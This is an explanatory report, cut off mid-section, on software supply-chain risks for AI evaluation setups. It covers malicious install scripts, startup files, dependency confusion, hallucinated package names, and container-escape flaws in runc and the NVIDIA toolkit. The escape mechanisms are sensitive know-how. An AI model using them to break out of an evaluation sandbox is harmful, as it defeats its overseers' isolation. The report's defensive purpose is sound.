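# Registries, package caches and model hubs as places where AI workloads run other people's code

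## What an AI workload downloads, and where downloaded code can run

Work on an AI model usually begins with downloads. A team that wants to measure how well a model writes code needs the model, a set of test problems, the software libraries that load and run them, and an isolated place to run the model's code. Hardly any team writes all of this itself. Companies, universities and volunteers publish the pieces on public sites, and an automated job downloads them, often hundreds at a time.

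Many of these downloads contain programs, and some run automatically when a tool installs a package or a library loads a model. The team is then running strangers' code on its own machines. Much of that code runs outside the container that isolates the tested model, so the container protects the team less than one might expect.

A dataset can also do harm without running any code, if someone plants examples in it that teach a model bad behaviour. This is data poisoning, which needs separate defences and is not the subject here.

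An artifact is any file or bundle that a workload downloads, and there are four kinds:

- A container image is a complete file system for a small isolated environment, together with the settings for starting a program in it. Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, exists in this form.
- A package is a bundle of library code, such as the Python testing tool pytest.
- A model arrives as a set of files: the weights (the numbers that training produced), settings, and sometimes Python code. OpenAI's GPT-2 is one that anyone can download.
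- A dataset is a collection of records, such as the 2,294 programming problems of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in Python projects.

Images and packages come from registries, servers that store them and serve them by name and version. GitHub Container Registry does this for images and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python packages. Models and datasets mostly come from a hub, a public site where users publish them as repositories of files; Hugging Face is the best known. (Docker Hub, despite its name, is a registry.)

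When many machines need the same files, a team often runs its own server between them and the outside registry. A pull-through cache fetches an artifact from the outside registry on the first request, keeps a copy, and answers later requests from that copy. Distribution's *Registry as a pull through cache* describes this mode in an open-source registry program. A mirror holds copies that someone chose and loaded in advance, and it fetches nothing on request. Sidero Labs, which makes an operating system for server clusters, describes filling one for machines with no internet connection. People use the terms loosely, and Distribution's developers call their pull-through cache a "registry mirror". The difference still matters for security, because a cache needs outside access and fetches files when its clients request them, while a mirror can work without doing either.

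### An invented example

Suppose a team tests an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on an invented benchmark of 500 coding tasks, each with its own container image. The team uses eight machines behind a shared pull-through cache, installs about 150 Python packages on each machine, and loads one dataset with the task descriptions. The model and the program that runs the test run directly on each machine (the host). Commands the model writes run in a sandbox, here an isolated container that the host starts from the task's image.

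| What the team downloads | How many | From where | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: weights, settings, perhaps Python files | 1 | Hub | The developer, or a user who uploaded a copy |
| Task images | 500 | Container registry | The group that built them |
| Software already inside the images | Varies by task | Comes with the image | Linux distributors, package maintainers, the projects under test |
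| Packages on the host | About 150 | PyPI | The maintainers of each package |
| Dataset | 1 | Hub | The benchmark's authors |

That makes about 652 artifacts, and the third row involves many more publishers than it shows. A real counterpart is the set of images that Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with one image per problem. The build starts from Ubuntu 22.04 and adds system packages from Ubuntu's archive. It then runs an installer from the company Anaconda, installs Python packages, and copies the project under test from GitHub. The build files generally do not fix the versions of those packages, so two builds from the same files on different days may differ, as Epoch AI points out. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes the same structure in layers, with a base image, about 60 environment images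 built on it, and the task images built on those. Malicious code in the base image would therefore reach every task image later built on it.

Running SWE-bench also requires the downloads in the table's other rows. Its quick-start instructions have the user load the dataset from Hugging Face, copy the test program from GitHub and install it with pip, Python's standard package installer.

### Tags and digests

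A request for an image usually ends in a tag, a readable version label such as `latest` or `3.13`. The image's owner can later point the tag at different content. A digest is a cryptographic hash, a long string computed from the content's bytes, so it changes if the bytes change. In the example in Docker's *Image digests*, the tag `3.13` of a Python image leads to a list of images for different processors, and the one for ordinary Intel and AMD machines has a digest that begins `sha256:94a0`. People mostly use tags because digests are not very user-friendly, according to ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*.

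Whether a client requests an image by tag or by digest determines what a hash check proves. Under the standard of the Open Container Initiative, the industry body for container formats, a client normally first requests a manifest, a short document that lists the image's layers by digest. It then downloads the layers and checks each one's hash against the manifest. If the client asked by tag, it has to trust the registry to send the right manifest. Whoever controls the registry, or a cache on the way to it, can serve a different manifest with layers that match it, and every check will pass. If the client asked by digest, it can also hash the manifest and compare the result with the digest it requested.

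The expected digest has to come from a trustworthy source. Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* says that a client can verify content from an insecure source if the digest itself arrived securely. For Python packages, PyPI supplies a hash with each download link, and pip checks it. But pip's *Secure installs* describes this as protection against corrupted downloads and "not a useful guard against tampering", because the hash comes from the same remote server as the file. To guard against tampering, pip must check the file against hashes that the user has stored locally.

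In the invented example, the difference could show up halfway through a run. Suppose half the machines pull their images on Monday and the other half on Thursday, and the publisher moves the tags on Wednesday. Distribution's cache checks the outside registry whenever a client pulls by tag and fetches any newer content, so the two halves would test the model in different images even though nobody on the team had changed a setting. Epoch AI's post describes images whose only tag is `latest`, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, still pulls them by that tag in its instructions for running the benchmark. Users can instead look up the images' digests and pull by those.

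A digest check shows only that the downloaded bytes are the ones somebody chose earlier, so it still passes if those bytes were malicious from the start.

### The stages of a download

To run one of the 500 task images, the host uses a container engine, a program that downloads images and starts containers. The engine first resolves the name by sending the image's name and tag to the cache, which returns a manifest. It then fetches the layers and verifies them. The Open Container Initiative recommends checking the size first and then the hash, and avoiding heavy processing before the hash is checked. This is sensible because a program that parses unchecked bytes exposes its bugs to whoever sent them. Next, the engine unpacks the layers onto the host's disk, commonly with administrator rights. It doesn't need to install anything, because whoever built the image already did that. Finally, the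 engine starts the container, and the image's program runs inside the sandbox.

Downloaded code in an image should run only at the final stage, but some Python packages can run code before they are installed. Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is ready to install, and according to *Use “pip install” safely*, installing one consists only of unpacking it and moving the files into place. A source package may first need building, and its build instructions are themselves code. This code can run before pip has decided what to install, because pip needs the package's metadata, such as its list of dependencies, to make that decision. pip's *Build System Interface* explains that pip sets up a temporary environment, installs the tools the package requires for its build, and can then produce the metadata by calling the build program that the package's author chose.

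| Stage | Can downloaded code run? | With whose permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a name | Images: no. Python source packages: yes, to produce metadata | The account that runs pip |
| Fetch | Not by design, but the cache must process the request and the reply | The cache's own account |
| Verify | Not by design | The program that checks the hash |
| Unpack | Not by design; a bug in the unpacking program could allow it | The container engine or installer on the host |
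| Install or load | Yes, for source packages, and for some model and dataset formats | The account that installs or loads |
| Run | Yes | The container's user in the sandbox, or the host account for packages on the host |

Loading a model or dataset can run downloaded code in two ways. With some file formats, deserialization (turning a stored file back into objects in memory) can call functions. The library doing the loading can also download and run Python files from the hub repository, known as remote code.

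The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because downloaded code usually has the same rights as the process that started it. If an engineer installs a package while logged in to an account that can read the team's access keys, the package's build code can read them too.

### Four places where the code can run

The table shows the download from the client's side. Across the whole chain, code from an artifact or an attack carried in a request can take effect in four places.

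The hub's own servers are the farthest from the workload. Besides storing files, a hub processes what users upload, for example to show a preview of a dataset, and that processing can go wrong before any customer downloads anything. Intruders got into Hugging Face in July 2026, and an attacker with enough control there could change what every later visitor receives.

The cache is closer to the team, and in the example all eight machines depend on it. It parses requests from inside and replies from outside, and a bug in how it handles either may let someone take it over. JFrog's Artifactory, a commercial product of this type, has had flaws. Attackers may also target a cache for what it holds. Distribution's cache can store a username and password for Docker Hub, and its developers warn that everything private which that account can see becomes available through the cache unless the operator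 adds authentication.

Most of the different kinds of download in the example end up on the evaluator's host. The host installs the 150 packages and loads the model and the dataset. The 500 images run elsewhere, but the host's container engine unpacks them first. The host also tends to hold what a team would least like to lose, such as access keys and the test results.

Finally, the sandbox runs the programs in the task images, the commands the tested model writes, and any packages the model installs.

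A sandbox restricts only the processes that run inside it. The hub and the cache are separate machines or services that run code under their own accounts. On the host, package code may run before the first sandbox exists, and the model loads in an ordinary process outside the sandbox. Even if the sandbox stopped every attempt to break out, a package installed on the host could still leak the team's access keys.

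If the model being tested is allowed to install packages, its sandbox needs access to the package cache, which fetches them from the internet on the model's behalf. A request from inside the container can therefore make a more privileged program act outside it, even though the container boundary remains intact. How much that matters depends on what the cache will fetch and how well it handles hostile input.

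### Documented behaviour and flaws

Downloaded code can run because the tool is designed to run it, or because the tool fails to do what the user told it. pip is an example of the first. Its developers state in the manual that, by default, installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", and they explain how to change this by accepting only wheels and requiring locally stored hashes. Anyone who reads the manual can predict the behaviour and decide whether to accept it.

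npm, the package installer for JavaScript, has supplied an example of each. For years it ran installation scripts from every package that a project depended on, as its documentation described, and a cautious user could switch them off with the option `--ignore-scripts`. But the option did not cover everything. A project can depend on code that comes straight from a repository in Git, the version-control system, instead of from npm's registry. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) disclosed that such a dependency could bring its own configuration file, change which program npm used as Git, and so run code during installation even with `--ignore-scripts` on. The user had refused and the code ran anyway, which makes it a flaw in the sense that matters here.

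When downloaded code runs through documented behaviour, a team needs to know which setting controls that behaviour and use it. If the code runs because of a flaw, the team needs a corrected version of the software or a barrier that still works when the setting fails, such as installing packages on a machine that holds no keys.

Normal operation can become a fault when developers change a default. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm would run installation scripts only with the user's explicit approval and would refuse Git dependencies unless the user allowed them. Both defaults took effect with version 12 in July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). An installation script that runs without approval is therefore a fault in version 12, though it was normal in version 11. The option to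 refuse Git dependencies had existed since February, but GitHub left it off by default to avoid breaking existing projects. If a team stays on version 11 and sets only `--ignore-scripts`, npm will still accept Git dependencies.

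## Packages that run code when installed or imported

The npm settings in the previous section cover only installation, but a package's code can also run later, when Python starts or when a program loads the package. The right defence therefore depends partly on when the code runs, and partly on how the package reached the machine, because a tool can fetch the wrong package or a bad version of the right one.

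### When package code runs

A package's code can first run during the build, when pip runs a source package's own build program. Installing a wheel runs none of the package's code, which makes wheels safer, but only at that stage. A wheel can contain any code the publisher likes, and that code runs as soon as something calls it.

An npm package can include commands that run at set stages of its installation. Many of these lifecycle scripts, such as `preinstall` and `postinstall`, are harmless, for instance those that compile code for the user's processor. GitHub explains in a review of its recent security changes that attackers use them for speed, because they run on every machine that installs the package, without anyone having to use it first. npm also used to start a build automatically if a package contained a file called `binding.gyp`, even when the package declared no script. Socket,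 a company that tracks malicious packages, reports that attackers exploited this to evade scanners that checked only declared scripts. npm 12 blocks these implicit builds as well.

A sandbox does not protect developers from install scripts that run outside it. Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a malicious version of the npm package that developers use to connect to it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's account of the incident, a `preinstall` script searched the machine for access tokens and other credentials. The script ran on the developer's workstation or build server, outside the sandbox, so the attack did not involve a failure of Tensorlake's isolation. It ran during installation, even if the developer never imported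 the package or started a Tensorlake job.

Python can also run a package's code at startup, even if no program imports the package. Each time Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in the directory that holds installed packages. These files normally list extra directories to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, contained a malicious `.pth` file. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, explains that the file ran whenever any Python program started in the environment where LiteLLM was installed, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the malware as running on install. The difference is small in practice, since the next Python program would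 trigger the malware, but it means that refusing to build source packages would not have helped.

Finally, malicious code can run through an ordinary import. Python executes a module's code from top to bottom when a program imports it, so a malicious module needs no special hook. In the December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a package called torchtriton contained a malicious program that ran when someone imported `triton`, so a machine that had only installed the package could still be unharmed. PyTorch says its own library did not import `triton` by default.

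### How a bad package gets chosen

In the simplest method, an attacker registers a look-alike name, one typo away from that of a popular package, and waits for someone to make the typo. Anyone can publish on PyPI, and users create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Most of the malware on PyPI comes in new look-alike packages or in packages that an attacker plans to persuade people to install. A team whose package list is correct faces little risk from look-alikes until someone adds a name to the list.

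Dependency confusion can affect people who type every package name correctly. Many projects keep some packages on a private server and take the rest from a public registry. If an installer searches both, an outsider can register the name of a private package on the public registry, and the installer may install the outsider's version instead.

PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building AI models, publishes daily test builds called nightlies. In 2022 the nightlies needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one because, according to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's server. This affected people who installed the Linux nightlies with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022, but not users of the stable release.

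The malicious program collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. These queries normally look up the addresses of sites, and a network may allow them even where it blocks web traffic. PyTorch responded by renaming the dependency and registering a harmless placeholder on PyPI. According to the cloud security company Wiz (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't easily check that, and the affected users had lost control of their keys even if it was true.

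An attacker who steals publishing rights can release malicious code under a package's real name. LiteLLM's automated build system ran a security scanner, Trivy, without pinning it to a specific version, and a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials that the project used to publish releases. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, attribute the compromise in *Security Townhall Updates* to the unpinned scanner, long-lived credentials stored where it could read them, and a single environment shared by all the build steps. On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was unaffected, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

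Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone by LiteLLM's account. The download count also supports the longer period, since users fetched the bad versions over 119,000 times, and LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would give only 68,000 installs across all versions in 40 minutes.

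PyPI estimates from the same numbers that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs simply took the newest version. That share is worrying because LiteLLM sits between programs and paid AI services. The number of victims can't be determined from this estimate, since automated systems may download a package many times.

The code in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 copied SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. It also looked for access to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. If it found a suitable token, it read every secret in the cluster and tried to start a privileged container on each machine, according to FutureSearch. A team that runs its sandboxes on such a cluster could therefore lose much more than the host where it installed LiteLLM.

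Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library, was attacked twice in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how the attacker first tampered with a cache that the project used to build its releases, so the official build process published malicious code under the project's own name. In the second round, the attacker used an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. Each round produced two bad versions. The first bad version was available for about 12 hours from the evening of 4 December, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*. The visible effect was milder than at LiteLLM. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the code installed a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine.

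In the first round, signed records of where the package came from correctly showed that the project's normal process had published the release. A user who checked only for the expected publisher would therefore have accepted the package. The records did help PyPI's investigators tell early on that the attacker had got into either the source or the build.

After both incidents PyPI recommended Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived permission for a particular repository and build process. This removes the kind of credential that LiteLLM lost. However, npm's version identified the repository by name alone, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted it, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package without stealing a token. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security, which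 found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Most were obscure, with a few hundred downloads a month on average. GitHub says it has shipped fixes, and Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in an attack.

### When a coding agent chooses

FutureSearch got the malicious version of LiteLLM through a plugin running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The plugin depended on LiteLLM indirectly, so the installer fetched the malicious version. Because of a bug in the malware, its startup file launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated with help from another AI tool, and FutureSearch reported the package. Without the crash, the theft could easily have gone unnoticed for longer.

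Agents also install packages that no person has asked for by name. According to Help Net Security, Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. The estimate is rough because it excludes dependencies and comes from one firm's data on dozens of organisations. Even so, installs on this scale suggest that nobody is reviewing most of these choices.

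A language model can also write code that depends on a package that does not exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the registries. The average share of invented packages was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones, with 205,474 different invented names in all. An attacker can register such a name in advance if it is predictable, and some were. The researchers took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of those names came back every time.

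The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, and its percentages should not be applied to models from 2026. It also examined code the models wrote, not installations by an agent that can search a registry and read error messages. The mechanism still matters even if the rate has fallen a lot, because an agent may install hundreds of packages and a single mistake can be enough to run an attacker's code. Checking that a name exists is a weak safeguard, because the check passes once an attacker has registered the name.

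For an evaluation, much depends on who can add a package. The host's 150 packages in the invented example come from a list that the team can review beforehand. If the tested model may install packages in its sandbox, its choices are not on that list, and the team has to decide whether to let it pick from the whole registry or from an approved set. (A tested model that can publish packages raises a further problem, which belongs in the threat model.)

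### Blocking install scripts and source builds

npm 12 stores the user's approvals of install scripts in the project's own settings file, so that a team can share them. pnpm, an alternative installer for the same JavaScript packages, made scripts opt-in with version 10 in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did, according to release dates that Stéphane Robert looked up in npm's registry.

npm and pnpm treat unreviewed scripts differently. Socket explains that npm prints a warning and continues unless the user chooses a strict mode. InfoQ (2026) reports that pnpm 11 has its strict setting on by default and stops with an error. The difference matters in automated jobs, where nobody reads the warnings.

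Blocking a package's install script does not stop its other code from running on import. An attacker who can't use `postinstall` can move the same payload into the main module, where it runs when a program loads the package. Blocking scripts still reduces the damage, because this route is slower and some installed packages are never loaded. It also removes the route used against Tensorlake's users, unless someone had approved the script.

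Approval also depends on people. OpenSourceMalware expects developers with deadlines to click through npm's requests, as they do with browser permissions. It cites Microsoft's code editor VS Code, where attackers kept using malicious task files after Microsoft stopped the files from running automatically in January 2026. The warning is fair, but the example is weak evidence of how well the setting works. Attackers may continue with a method that now catches far fewer people, and the comparison doesn't include victim counts from before and after the change.

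For Python, the corresponding step is to accept only wheels. This prevents build programs from running on the host but rules out packages that exist only as source. It would not have stopped the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, and it does not stop code that runs on import.

The files a wheel installs can depend on the program that unpacks it. A wheel is a ZIP archive, and uv, a newer Python installer, extracted some unusual archives differently from installers that use Python's standard library. An attacker could in principle have built a wheel in which a scanner saw harmless files and uv installed others. PyPI now rejects archives built this way and says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference through its registry.

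### Locking packages by hash

A hash-locked list, or lock file, records the exact version and hash of every package a project needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. A list of version numbers alone is weaker, and PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many people treat as a lock file, contains no hashes.

The LiteLLM attack did not affect the project's official Docker image because its build listed exact versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM. A lock file with hashes would also defeat dependency confusion if the team had made it from the genuine package, since a stranger's package with the same name would have a different hash. It also protects against later changes to a version the team already uses. Trent (2026) notes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that PyPI has made one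 such change harder by freezing older releases on its servers.

Lock files still leave a team exposed when it updates its dependencies. A team that created its lock file at noon UTC on 24 March 2026 could have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM package, and every machine would then have installed that file with every check passing. People who use nightly builds are at particular risk because they update constantly.

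A lock file also protects only the installations that use it. LiteLLM's official image had fixed versions, but the scanner in the project's build system did not, and the attackers exploited that. An agent that runs its own install command may also bypass the project's lock file.

### Waiting before accepting new releases

A waiting period makes the installer ignore versions published in the last day or week, in the hope that someone will discover a malicious release before the wait is over. pnpm's developers justify the setting by saying that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. The malicious LiteLLM and Ultralytics releases stayed available for longer than that, though less than a day, and the malicious torchtriton package for up to about five days.

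| Malicious release | Time before removal or detection | Would a one-day wait have blocked it? | Would a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Up to about five days | Only on the first day | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | About 12 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Tensorlake, 2026 | Detected after about 11 minutes | Yes, if npm removed it within the day | Yes, if npm removed it within the week |

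The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it makes the method look more effective than it is. A malicious release that goes undetected for a month would get through either waiting period, and nobody can count those still undiscovered.

It is also unclear whether waiting would still work if everyone did it. InfoQ reports that when pnpm 11 introduced its wait, developers argued online about whether the delay would help detection. Detection doesn't rely only on victims. Security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, another package hit by the same campaign as LiteLLM, though PyPI still took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it. But FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had already installed it. If all users had waited a day, the crash that exposed the malware would have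 happened a day later or not at all. Waiting seems sound while scanners work and some people install early, but its success so far doesn't prove that it would work equally well if everyone waited.

Waiting also delays fixes for security holes, including ones that attackers may already be using. A team that waits a week to install such a fix stays exposed for that week. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026, but GitHub exempts security updates. npm's optional wait can also delay a fix, and npm's change log lists a warning for that case. PyPI advises users to combine a wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that they can make exceptions when needed.

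Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a server between a company and the public registries that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days, it refused 71 downloads, or about six a day. Those he examined were normal releases of popular tools. This much disruption to everyday work seems tolerable, but the evidence comes from one company over a short period.

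Engineers and agents can forget to set the wait on each machine, but a shared server can apply it to every installation that passes through. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a similar service from GitHub, which checks npm packages against a company's policy, including a minimum age, before they reach a build or a coding agent. The service takes the release date from the package's metadata, so the wait is only as reliable as that date. A shared server is also another program that can have flaws.

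Deleting a package from a registry does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. FutureSearch told LiteLLM users to clear their installers' local caches, because a later installation could otherwise use the malicious wheel from the cache.

### What the installers do by default

In late 2026 the defaults of the four common installers still differ a good deal:

| Installer | Package code during installation | Wait for new releases |
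|---|---|---|
| pip | Build programs of source packages may run | None unless the user sets one |
| uv | Build programs of source packages may run | None unless the user sets one |
| npm 12 | Dependencies' scripts run only if approved | None unless the user sets one |
| pnpm 11 | Dependencies' scripts run only if approved | One day |

pip 26.0 lets users exclude anything published after a fixed date, and PyPI announced that version 26.1 would accept a period such as three days. uv already accepts one. npm gained its optional wait in February 2026, according to Robert. Only pnpm turns one on by itself, and its default is softer than the table suggests. As of version 11.1.3, if pnpm settles on a version less than a day old, it can add that version to its list of exceptions and install it anyway. Users who want it to stop have to choose the strict mode.

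For the 150 host packages in the invented example, the team could choose versions at least a week old, record their hashes, and have all eight machines install only those wheels. That would have kept out every malicious release in the table above, assuming the registries removed each one within the week. A malicious release that nobody had noticed after eight days could still get in, and the first program to import it would run its code on the host, with access to any keys the team had left there.

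## Container images, from download to running container

A container image can hold thousands of programs, and downloading it normally runs none of them. The team in the invented example could keep all 500 task images on its eight machines for months without running any code from them. The danger comes from the host programs that unpack, build on and start images. These programs process files and settings that a stranger chose, and they usually have administrator rights.

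### What an image contains

An image consists of layers, a configuration file, and a manifest that lists both by digest. Each layer is an archive that can add files, replace files from the layers below it, or mark them as deleted. Stacked together, the layers form the container's file system. In a SWE-bench image, the bottom layer holds Ubuntu and a higher one holds the project whose bug the model must fix.

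The configuration tells the engine how to start a container from those files. Six of its settings matter here:

| Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Entrypoint | The program that starts first |
| Environment variables | Named values that programs read as they start |
| User | The account under which the first program runs |
| Working directory | The directory in which that program starts |
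| Labels | Free-form notes, such as a version number, that other tools can read |
| ONBUILD | Instructions to carry out when someone builds another image on this one |

The image's author chooses these values, and whoever starts the container can override most of them, but an automated job that starts 500 images tends to keep the author's choices. If the author names no user, the first program runs as root, Linux's administrator account. Root inside a container has fewer powers than root on the host, but some of the flaws below can be exploited only from a root account.

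### Which host program does what

Several programs on the host share the work. Docker Engine, also known as Moby, takes the user's commands. Either it or containerd downloads and unpacks the layers. Kubernetes often uses containerd directly. BuildKit builds new images from a Dockerfile, a text file of build steps. runc starts containers, and on machines with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the NVIDIA Container Toolkit helps start them.

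| Stage | Host program | Do the image's programs run? |
|---|---|---|
| Download and unpack | Docker Engine or containerd | No |
| Build on top of the image | BuildKit | Yes, in temporary build containers |
| Start a container | runc, with the NVIDIA toolkit on GPU hosts | Yes, after runc has set up the container |
| Copy files in or out | Docker Engine and its command-line tool | Not by design |

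Downloading a container image doesn't run any of its code. The engine writes the programs in the image's layers to disk just as it writes text files, and it starts a program only when someone builds on the image or runs a container from it.

### Flaws in unpacking

If a program unpacking a container image checks where a file should go, and that location changes before the program writes the file, the file can land outside the image's directory. containerd had this flaw, CVE-2025-47290, only in version 2.1.0. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-47290 Containerd vulnerable to host filesystem access during image unpack*, a crafted image could change the host's files while containerd was still unpacking it. An attacker who can write anywhere on a host can usually get code to run there later, for instance by replacing a program that the host starts every day.

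A newer flaw, CVE-2026-53493, lets a crafted image use up a machine's processor time and memory during the download. Jack (2026), in *containerd CVE-2026-53493*, rated it moderate and knew of no attacks as of late September. In another 2026 containerd flaw, the memory runs out slightly later, when containerd creates a container from the image, and Linux then kills containerd. Neither flaw gives an attacker control of the host, but either could spoil an evaluation. One bad image among the 500 could stop a machine halfway through, and a poorly written test program might record the interrupted tasks as failures by the model.

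Flaws in unpacking also make it risky to inspect an image before running it, as is commonly advised. If a scanner unpacks the image on the evaluation host, the image can exploit those flaws during the scan, so it is safer to inspect it on a separate machine that holds no keys.

### Building on someone else's image

An image's programs often run for the first time during a build. Each command in a Dockerfile runs in a temporary container made from the base image and the earlier steps, so a team that builds its own task images runs the base image's code even if it never starts the finished image.

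With the ONBUILD instruction, the author of a base image can store a command in the image's configuration, and BuildKit runs it when another Dockerfile builds on that image. The second Dockerfile doesn't contain the command, so someone who reviews only that file won't see it. This behaviour is documented and has legitimate uses, such as installing the dependencies a project lists. The command runs inside the build container, where it can reach the files the build has copied in and, by default, the network.

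A Dockerfile can also name a front end, which is a separate image with a program that interprets the rest of the file. In BuildKit before version 0.28.1, a malicious front end could write files outside the directory BuildKit set aside for it. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33747* notes that the flaw requires an untrusted front end and builds with Docker's standard one are safe. A line at the top of the Dockerfile sets the front end, so reviewers should check it before anyone builds the image.

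### Leaky Vessels

In January 2024, Docker and the maintainers of runc published fixes for four flaws that researchers at Snyk had found and named Leaky Vessels. Three were in BuildKit and could let a malicious build read host files, delete them, or start a container with extra privileges it had not been granted. The fourth, in runc, was more serious for anyone who only ran other people's images.

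While runc prepares a container, it opens directories on the host. It should close them before the image's program starts, but the affected versions left one open. Snyk's *leaky vessels docker runc container breakout vulnerabilities* describes this as an order-of-operations fault. An image with a specially chosen working directory could make its first program start in the host's file system instead of the container's. The program could then read files and overwrite some programs on the host, which amounts to a full escape.

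Docker warned that a malicious image could exploit the runc flaw under Docker or Kubernetes without any unusual options. A team that started 500 public images with default settings was therefore relying entirely on their publishers.

Docker fixed two other flaws at the same time, one of which could corrupt a build without a container escape. Docker's older build program saves the results of earlier steps and reuses them. An attacker who knew a team's Dockerfile could craft an image that the program would mistake for a saved result. Benchmarks usually publish their Dockerfiles, so attackers can read them. However, the main form of the flaw affected only images built from an empty base, which excludes Epoch AI's images because they start from Ubuntu.

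### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container can't normally use the host's GPU, because it has neither the host's drivers nor access to the device. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both through hooks, which are small programs that run on the host at fixed moments while a container starts. The hooks need high privileges because they change the container from outside.

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in how one of these hooks started. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, written by the researchers who found the flaw, explains that hooks of this type inherit the container's environment variables unless someone configures them not to. Those variables come from the image, and some of them change which code a Linux program loads as it starts. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working directory, so an image could make the hook load code from the image itself. That code ran as root on the host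 before the container's own program started, so restrictions on that program could not stop it.

The attack worked only on hosts that used the toolkit to start the container, because on other hosts no privileged program would have read the variable that the image set.

Wiz worried most about cloud services that run several customers' containers on shared GPU machines, where one customer could take over the host and read the others' data and models. The same flaw affects an evaluator who runs public images, because a malicious image could take over the evaluator's machine. Wiz advised teams to first update hosts that run untrusted or public images, whether or not those hosts are reachable from the internet, since the attack arrives inside the image.

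NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10. Wiz, which sells cloud security, estimated that it affected 37 percent of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News' *critical nvidia container toolkit flaw* (2025). That figure gives little indication of how many of those environments ran strangers' images. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks in the flaw's catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

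Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Releases before 1.17.5 were affected only if they used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe devices to containers. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit on Kubernetes machines. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the operator as affected, but NVIDIA's list stops at 25.3.0. NVIDIA is probably right, because AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* gives 25.3.1 as the corrected version, and Wiz's own workaround instructions are for versions before 25.3.1. Teams that could not update could switch off the hook.

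The toolkit had similar flaws before and after this one. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists one from 2024 in which a crafted image could reach the host's files, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes another with the same effect. In both, something could change after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. The same was true of a 2026 flaw that Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates 8.5 and that version 1.19.1 fixes. Given this record, a team should expect more flaws, and it makes sense to keep the toolkit away from containers that don't need it. In the invented example, the task containers only run the model's commands, so the team can start them without GPU access, and the NVIDIA hooks then never handle the 500 task images.

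### The runc flaws of November 2025

Linux presents many of its settings as files in a directory called `/proc`. Some of these settings apply to the whole machine, so runc covers their files before it starts a container's program. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), written on behalf of runc's maintainers, describes three flaws that let an attacker interfere with this step.

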